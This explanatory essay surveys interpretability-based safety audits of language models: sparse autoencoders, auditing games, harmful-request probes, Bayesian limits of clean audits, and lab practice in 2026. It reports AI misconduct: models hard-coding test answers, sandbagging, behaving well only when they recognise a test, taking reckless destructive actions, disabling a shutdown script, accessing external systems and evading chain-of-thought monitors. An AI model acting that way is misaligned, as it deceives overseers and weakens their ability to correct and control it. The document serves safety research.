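An agent may miss a planted behaviour even when the SAE finds a feature related to it. One such behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected answers to the tests. The SAE found a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating. An SAE that captured more of the model's activity would probably not have helped, because this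 one had already found the relevant feature.

Tools can also distract agents from better approaches. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agents spent their effort investigating these false confessions. The SAE and activation-oracle results were also too long to use until Sheshadri and colleagues filtered them in several stages.

More capable agents might use such clues better. But the planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because training a model for one narrow purpose changes a small and fairly readable part of its activity. All the main results also come from a single base model.

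*AuditBench* doesn't show that questioning a model is always enough. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game in which auditors without access to the models' internals couldn't identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests. In another study they cite, an AI agent that compared a model's activations before and after extra training identified the subject of that training significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

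A more recent test used behaviour that nobody had planted. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIVE, an automated system that looks for unexpected behaviour in language models. It tests explanations of that behaviour by editing the prompt and checking whether the response changes as predicted. Agents with tools for reading activations predicted the effects of these edits no better than agents that had only read the transcript.

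This avoids the objection that planted behaviours are artificial. But predicting how an edit will change a response is a different task from finding a hidden goal, and a tool might help with only one of them.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a simpler comparison, which tested whether SAE features could help detect harmful requests, including ones disguised to get around a model's safeguards.

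The rival method was a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations from labelled examples. If $x$ is an activation, the probe estimates the probability that the request is harmful as

$$p = \sigma(w\cdot x + b)$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$, and $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The SAE version uses only a small set $S$ of features:

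$$p = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i\in S} v_i\,f_i(x) + c\Big), \qquad |S| = k$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$, and training sets the weights $v_i$ and the offset $c$. The team expected the SAE version to do better on unfamiliar requests because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples than one that can use every number in the activation.

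To test this, the team used different datasets for training and for the final test, and left two disguises out of the training data. Some harmless prompts combined harmful text with a harmless instruction, such as repeating the text in capital letters. There were 4,046 training examples and 3,850 unfamiliar ones, and the activations came from layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 9B.

The measure was AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and more than 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data properly. About 20 features together could, and they also worked on new prompts of the familiar kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite result.

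Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAEs also lost some of the relevant information. A linear probe trained on the original SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activation scored only 0.002 lower on familiar test prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. Testing a detector only on familiar prompts can therefore hide the loss.

Smith and colleagues couldn't tell why the SAEs did worse. The necessary features might be missing or inaccurate. Or Gemma might have no simple representation of harmful intent, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many features to describe it.

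The SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless examples responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team corrected the data, which also helped the linear probe. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods without SAEs could detect such accidental patterns about as well.

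### What Google DeepMind decided

Smith and colleagues announced they would give less priority to fundamental SAE research for the time being. They thought SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability soon and might never. The probing result alone wouldn't have led to this decision, but other groups had also found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods on practical tasks, and researchers were finding more problems with the features themselves.

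The team planned instead to study differences between models, models with planted deception, and models that reason in writing before they answer. It still considered SAEs useful for investigating puzzling behaviour and said it might return to them. Google DeepMind released the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs later that year.

Marks disputed what the experiment showed, arguing that even if an SAE described every activation perfectly, a classifier using a few of its features might not generalise better than a linear probe. He thought the team had tested the claim that a classifier works better when it depends on only a few concepts, which wasn't really a claim about SAEs. A member of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent is an important task, so if linear probes can do it and SAEs can't, that still counts against SAEs.

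Both points have some merit. The result is good evidence about which tool to use for detecting harmful requests, but weaker evidence about how much auditors can learn from an SAE.

Some researchers hope SAEs will reveal problems nobody anticipated, because an SAE doesn't need labelled examples, whereas a linear probe does and so can only be used by someone who already knows what to look for. Marks thinks only about 35% of interpretability's expected value comes from such discoveries. He sees more value in cases where researchers know what worries them but can't collect examples that isolate it. For instance, a model that says what it believes gives the same answer as one that says what its user believes whenever the model and user agree. Another participant in the discussion doubted this would be a problem in practice if researchers put enough effort into creating the examples.

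Marks also doubts that a complete and highly accurate account of a model would be much more useful than a rough one. He argues that if interpretability will ever be useful, rough versions should already be useful.

### Audits of Claude before release

Anthropic uses rough versions of interpretability audits on its own models. Its June 2026 *Circuits Updates* describe the usual procedure. Researchers find transcripts in which a model behaves in a concerning way, then look for important features active in them. These features often represent something more general, such as distress or the model's awareness that it is being tested. Researchers can then use them to monitor other transcripts or to build attribution graphs.

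This procedure requires ordinary testing to find the behaviour first. Anthropic also calls it "unwieldy", because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. For Claude Opus 4.6, the team used contrastive prompts to isolate groups of relevant features, but it says such workarounds have had varying success.

Anthropic publishes its audit results in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks. According to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary, the card for Claude Mythos Preview includes analyses of the model's internals. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 and used similar methods to study how that model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour.

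A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in real use. In the main behavioural audit of Opus 4.7, fewer than 1% of transcripts mentioned evaluation, according to the website allthings.how. But when researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, its deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in earlier models, which the transcripts alone would not have shown.

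The result suggests that the ordinary tests made Opus 4.7 look more honest than it would be if it didn't suspect it was being tested. Another possible explanation is that suppressing the representation disrupted other processing, which changed the model's behavior. According to allthings.how, Anthropic called for further work and hadn't fully resolved the question before release. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview review a near-final draft of the assessment, and the review noted the time pressure and the open questions about awareness of testing.

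The card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that in behavioural tests, the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic writes that its interpretability analyses indicate the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This evidence made it less likely that the model didn't recognise the actions as wrong. That could affect how Anthropic tries to fix the problem, because teaching a model which actions are forbidden won't help much if it already represents them that way.

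### Related work at OpenAI

OpenAI has also used SAEs to study misalignment. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes earlier work on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more broadly. In that earlier work, researchers compared a model before and after such training and selected the SAE features whose activations had changed most.

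Comparing a model with an earlier version gives researchers far fewer features to examine than searching the whole SAE would. But they need a version from before the problem appeared, and the comparison won't reveal a problem that both versions share.

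## What does an audit that finds nothing prove when coverage is partial?

The successful audits found something. But labs also want to use interpretability to help decide whether a model is safe, and an audit of a safe model should find nothing. How much an empty result proves depends on how likely the audit was to find a problem if there was one.

### What the labs hope for

In the 2023 post announcing its neuron explanations, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to eventually interpret its largest models to detect alignment and safety problems before and after deployment. It added that its techniques still had a long way to go before they could reveal behaviours like dishonesty.

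In an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the longer run, he wanted a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding many kinds of problem, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would use it as doctors use an MRI scan, to diagnose a problem and then check whether the treatment is working. He thought these scans would probably be a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models.

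Amodei wants to look inside models mainly because a deceptive model may behave well when people test it. He compared testing behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists, which can teach you something but is obviously unreliable.

He said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI between 2030 and 2035. He worried that this might be too late, because extremely capable AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. That would be about 3% of the total, or closer to 1% excluding the features that never fired when Anthropic tested them.

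A month earlier, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had warned against exaggerating how ready their tools were for safety audits. They wrote that attribution graphs might "get lucky" and catch some problems, but that there was "a very significant likelihood" of missing the important computation. They called the gaps in their understanding "unacceptably large" if the goal is to guarantee that powerful AI is aligned and controllable.

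Lindsey and colleagues also considered using their method in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. They thought that finding no problems would probably justify only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous.

This doesn't contradict Amodei's essay, because he was predicting what future tools could do. Lindsey and colleagues were also optimistic that they could close the gap by working on the method's known limitations.

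An example in "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" shows how hard it is to conclude anything from an empty result. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the cosine of 23423 without suggesting an answer. Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The attribution graph showed no sign of a real calculation, so the researchers thought Haiku was probably guessing, but they couldn't rule out a computation that the graph had missed. Haiku might, for example, have favoured certain digits because the cosine of a random number is often close to 1 or −1. Since the graph can't rule out hidden arithmetic behind a single answer, it also can't rule out a hidden goal somewhere in the model.

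### How much a clean audit should change our minds

Bayes' rule gives a way to put numbers on this. Let $p$ be the probability that a model is dangerous before the audit, $d$ the share of dangerous models that the audit catches, and $f$ the share of safe models that it wrongly flags. If the audit finds nothing, the probability that the model is dangerous becomes

$$P(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{clean}) = \frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

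Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous and that the audit never flags a safe one. If it catches 25% of the dangerous models, the other 75 pass along with all 900 safe ones. A model that passes has a 7.7% chance of being dangerous (75 in 975), down from 10% before the audit. If the audit catches 90%, only 10 dangerous models pass, and that chance falls to 1.1% (10 in 910).

The same calculation gives these results for other starting points:

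| Probability before the audit | After a clean audit that catches 25% | That catches 90% | That catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.75% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 7.7% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 43% | 9.1% | 0.99% |

People who disagree about the risk before a clean audit will therefore still disagree afterwards, unless the audit catches almost everything. They start very far apart. Amodei observed that some people find the theoretical arguments for deceptive AI completely convincing, while others find them laughable.

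The detection rates in the table are illustrative. In particular, the 25% isn't Anthropic's figure of about a quarter of prompts, which describes how often attribution graphs gave researchers satisfying insight. The corresponding detection rate could be much higher or much lower. If a hidden goal affected every answer, and each graph had an independent 25% chance of revealing it, ten graphs would reveal it with probability

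$$1-0.75^{10}\approx 94\%$$

But if the goal affected only prompts on which the method fails, no number of graphs would reveal it.

Auditing games come closer to measuring a detection rate. In *AuditBench*, an agent that could only chat with the models identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of attempts, and the best tool raised this to 58%. However, planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. The success rates also come only from models that had something to find, so they don't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model.

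The formula also helps in judging Anthropic's goal for 2027 of detecting "most model problems", which could mean anything from just over half of them to nearly all. At a detection rate of 50%, a clean audit would lower a 10% risk to 5.3%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take a detection rate of about 99.1%.

### Why a finding is worth more than a clean result

An audit that misses most problems can still provide strong evidence when it finds one. Suppose again that it catches 25% of dangerous models, but now also wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it flags 25 dangerous ones and 45 safe ones. A flagged model then has a 36% chance of being dangerous, up from 10% before the audit, while a model that passes still has an 8.1% chance.

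Researchers can also investigate a finding further by suppressing the suspicious feature and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the features for reward-model biases. When an audit finds nothing, they have no feature to suppress and can only look again.

Repeating an audit helps only if the new audit could find what the last one missed. If five audits each catch 25% of dangerous models, independently of each other, and all five come back clean, the risk that the model is dangerous would fall from 10% to 2.6%. If all five miss the same models, the first clean audit would lower the risk to 7.7% and the other four would not lower it further.

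Finding a harmless explanation for an answer doesn't rule out a harmful one. Lindsey and colleagues found several different pathways behind almost every response they investigated, some reinforcing each other and some competing. An auditor who traces an answer to a harmless pathway may therefore have missed others.

Scanning a model again after treating it, as Amodei suggests, could also mislead developers. Retraining might remove the signs that the scan detects but leave the underlying tendency. The model would then pass the second scan, and the developers would be more confident in it than they were before the first.

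### Average coverage can hide the worst gaps

Average coverage can be high even when coverage of the text an auditor cares about most is very low. Suppose a sparse autoencoder (SAE) explains 80% of the variance in a model's activations on ordinary text but only 20% on unusual text, which makes up 1% of the total. If the activations vary equally on both kinds of text, the SAE explains 79.4% of the variance overall, and nobody could detect the problem from that figure.

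There are reasons to expect this pattern. Rare concepts are the least likely to have their own features. When Haiku refused the malware request with scrambled spelling, error nodes covered almost all of the scrambled words. A dangerous behaviour might appear only in response to a rare trigger, or when someone writes strangely to get around a model's safeguards.

The evidence isn't conclusive, though. An SAE without a feature for a rare concept may still reconstruct it from more general features. Some dangerous tendencies may involve common concepts. Anthropic found a feature for secrecy in Claude 3 Sonnet, and in the first auditing game, features related to the hidden goal were active in every conversation the researchers tried. Dangerous tendencies therefore may not always lie where coverage is lowest, but an auditor shouldn't assume that they get average coverage.

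### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, responded to the argument in Amodei's essay with *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025). He predicted that current approaches, with or without interpretability, would not produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent AI. He was writing in a personal capacity and said he used to hold the view he was criticising.

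According to that view, a sophisticated deceptive AI could say whatever people wanted to hear, but it would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. Nanda agrees that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but he thinks people forget to apply the same standard to interpretability, which has to deal with superposition and errors in its best tools. He thinks it would be incredibly hard to prove that a model contains no deceptive mechanism. He asks how much of the model someone would need to understand to be sure they hadn't missed one, and whether 90%, 99% or even 99.99% would be enough.

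He uses "highly reliable" to mean perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He is less sure about his forecast than about the weaknesses of today's methods. He says he can't predict what would happen if large numbers of advanced AI systems worked on interpretability, for example by inspecting every SAE feature in detail.

Nanda still recommends investing in interpretability as one layer of a "defence-in-depth" strategy. It would be useful partly because its errors would differ from those of behavioural tests.

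An invented example shows how much this could matter. Of the 100 dangerous models in 1,000, suppose behavioural tests catch 60 and interpretability catches 25. With behavioural tests alone, a model that passes has a 4.3% chance of being dangerous. Adding interpretability changes this as follows:

| Which models interpretability catches | Dangerous models that pass both | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
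| Only ones that behavioural tests also catch | 40 | 4.3% |
| The same share of those caught and those missed | 30 | 3.2% |
| Only ones that behavioural tests miss | 15 | 1.6% |

In the last case, the weaker method removes more than half of the remaining risk. Ranking tools by overall success rate can therefore undervalue a tool that finds problems the others miss.

Nanda's post led to a debate about whether incomplete understanding would be a problem. One participant suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part. This would remove any deceptive mechanism in the other 0.1%, so nobody would need to prove that none had existed.

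Current tools fall far short of this. Another participant knew of no explanation that accounted for more than 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers had tried to explain. Anthropic's replacement for its 18-layer model agreed with the original on only half of the test prompts. A further objection was that features might carry information their labels don't mention, for example in their exact strengths. Someone could then remove every feature they didn't think they understood and still leave the deception in place.

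Another comment on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* gives a reason to think that auditing games undervalue interpretability. Companies put far more effort into making commercial models seem friendly than researchers put into their test models, so what a commercial model writes may be a worse guide to what it is doing internally. Nanda agreed in principle, but thought some behavioural methods could still work. His suggestions included questioning many copies of a model separately to look for inconsistencies in their answers, and editing a model's written reasoning so that it seemed to have concluded that it wasn't in a test.

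A participant who works on controlling untrustworthy AI said that even if interpretability revealed that a model was deceptive, the finding might not convince anyone else. He was somewhat sceptical that evidence from a model's internals could persuade people without evidence from its behaviour.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave less priority to SAE research in March 2025, and at the end of the year it gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that even near-complete reverse-engineering still felt far out of reach, but it didn't think other researchers should necessarily stop trying.

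The team now measures its progress with "proxy tasks", tests on today's models that stand in for a longer-term safety goal, and gives the first auditing game as an example. It regretted spending much of 2024 trying to lower the reconstruction error of SAEs without knowing how low the error needed to be, or what a lower but still nonzero error would allow anyone to do. Nobody knows how to convert an SAE's variance explained into the share of dangerous models that an audit would catch.

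The team's main example of useful work comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Researchers found a direction in its activations that represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it, the model behaved badly about 8% of the time.

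So a behavioural audit that found nothing was wrong, and interpretability exposed the mistake with far from full coverage. The rate in ordinary use may not be 8%, because subtracting the direction only partly solved the problem. SAEs did no better here than this simpler method, and in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) also used this point to argue for the team's new approach.

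The team sometimes doesn't look inside the model at all. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that was supposed to shut it down, researchers first read its written reasoning and found that it had two conflicting instructions, to finish some maths problems and to allow the shutdown. Once they told it that the shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. They stopped there because the easiest method had answered their question.

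Proxy tasks also leave some problems untested. In DeepMind's example, a lie detector that recognises only explicit plans to lie could get excellent results on a test and still miss strategic deception. A high success rate on a proxy task therefore makes a clean audit result more credible only for problems like those in the task.

Some critics think the new approach will make interpretability worse at explaining models. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers will keep whatever beats simpler methods on a benchmark, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. It cites Anthropic's natural language autoencoders as a method that fails by both standards, because their descriptions can be false and nobody can trace a description to a particular part of the activation.

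Another critic argued that researchers who look only for near-term benefits are less likely to make fundamental discoveries, because nobody can predict how such discoveries will be useful. DeepMind's researchers think this may be true and disagree about how much undirected work the field needs. But they expect it is already overrepresented, because many researchers enjoy it most.

The DeepMind team's approach seems better suited to finding problems soon, and its results are easier to check. But it is less likely to ever show that a model has no problems, because that would require something closer to the complete account the team has stopped pursuing.

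### Critics of the whole programme

Others have long doubted that interpretability is worth the effort. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that almost anything people want to do with interpretability is probably easier without it. It makes this claim especially about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only to avoid being corrected. One researcher who commented on DeepMind's post had left interpretability out of an earlier list of unsolved safety problems, and considered the team's change of direction entirely foreseeable.

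*AuditBench* partly supports this view, since the best prompting tools outperformed every tool that used the models' internals. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 is evidence against the strongest version of it. Anthropic's behavioural tests had produced a rate of 0%, and changing the model's internal activity showed that this was misleading, though a cleverer behavioural test might have shown it too.

### Is it enough to find the relevant features?

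If an auditor is worried about one particular problem, coverage of the rest of the model may not matter. OpenAI's researchers suggested explaining only a few important behaviours for this reason. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes", which detect one thing at a time.

Researchers can test a probe on labelled examples and measure how often it misses what they are looking for. If it rarely misses, finding nothing is good evidence that this particular problem is absent, at least in text similar to the examples. Nobody can measure the miss rate of an open-ended search in the same way, because there is no list of everything it should have found.

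Auditors can only probe for problems that someone has thought of. Suppose that 60 of the 100 dangerous models have a problem that auditors expected, and 40 have one that nobody thought of. Even a probe that catches 95% of the expected cases, but none of the others, lets 43 dangerous models pass. A model that passes has a 4.6% chance of being dangerous, nearly half the chance before the audit.

Lindsey and colleagues make a similar argument for broader methods. Researchers can often test a hypothesis with a simple tool such as a probe, but forming the hypothesis is often the hardest part, and Lindsey and colleagues expect it to get harder as models grow more capable. Open-ended tools are therefore better for discovering which problems to look for, and targeted tools for ruling out known ones.

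This division also fits the audits so far. In Sonnet 4.5, the researchers had to find only one kind of representation, but they needed a reason to look for it.

### What weight do the labs give internal evidence in 2026?

OpenAI's recent safety documents put much of their emphasis on models' behaviour and written reasoning, which have also left gaps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in ways the existing tests hadn't captured when employees used it. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had learned, and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access.

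In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was expanding chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks models' written reasoning. It had previously concentrated this monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on its largest reinforcement-learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was also tightening network access and permissions across its research systems, after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. Network and permission controls limit what a model can do even if no one understands the model.

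The next month, OpenAI reported that models in the class of its new GPT-6 Astra could evade these chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence came from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's alignment tests, Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. OpenAI still concluded in Astra's system card that the results underlined the importance of "developing alignment auditing techniques beyond examining the model's chain of thought".

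This is a reason to want better interpretability, though OpenAI doesn't commit to any particular method in its conclusion. It also describes such techniques as still needing development. In 2023, OpenAI hoped to detect safety problems by interpreting its largest models, and that remains a research goal.

Anthropic has given internal evidence a more visible role. In its 2026 audits, suppressing Claude Opus 4.7's representations of being tested cast doubt on the model's apparent honesty. For Claude Mythos 5, internal evidence suggested that the model had represented its reckless actions as transgressive. Both results were based on what researchers found or changed inside the model, not on treating a failure to find something as evidence of safety, which Lindsey and colleagues had warned about.

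Amodei thought in 2025 that governments shouldn't yet require companies to perform "AI MRI" scans, because the practice was too undeveloped for a law to specify what companies should do. He preferred requiring them to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Outsiders would learn little from a clean result unless the disclosure also included how often the same audit finds problems that researchers have planted, and how often it raises false alarms on models without them.
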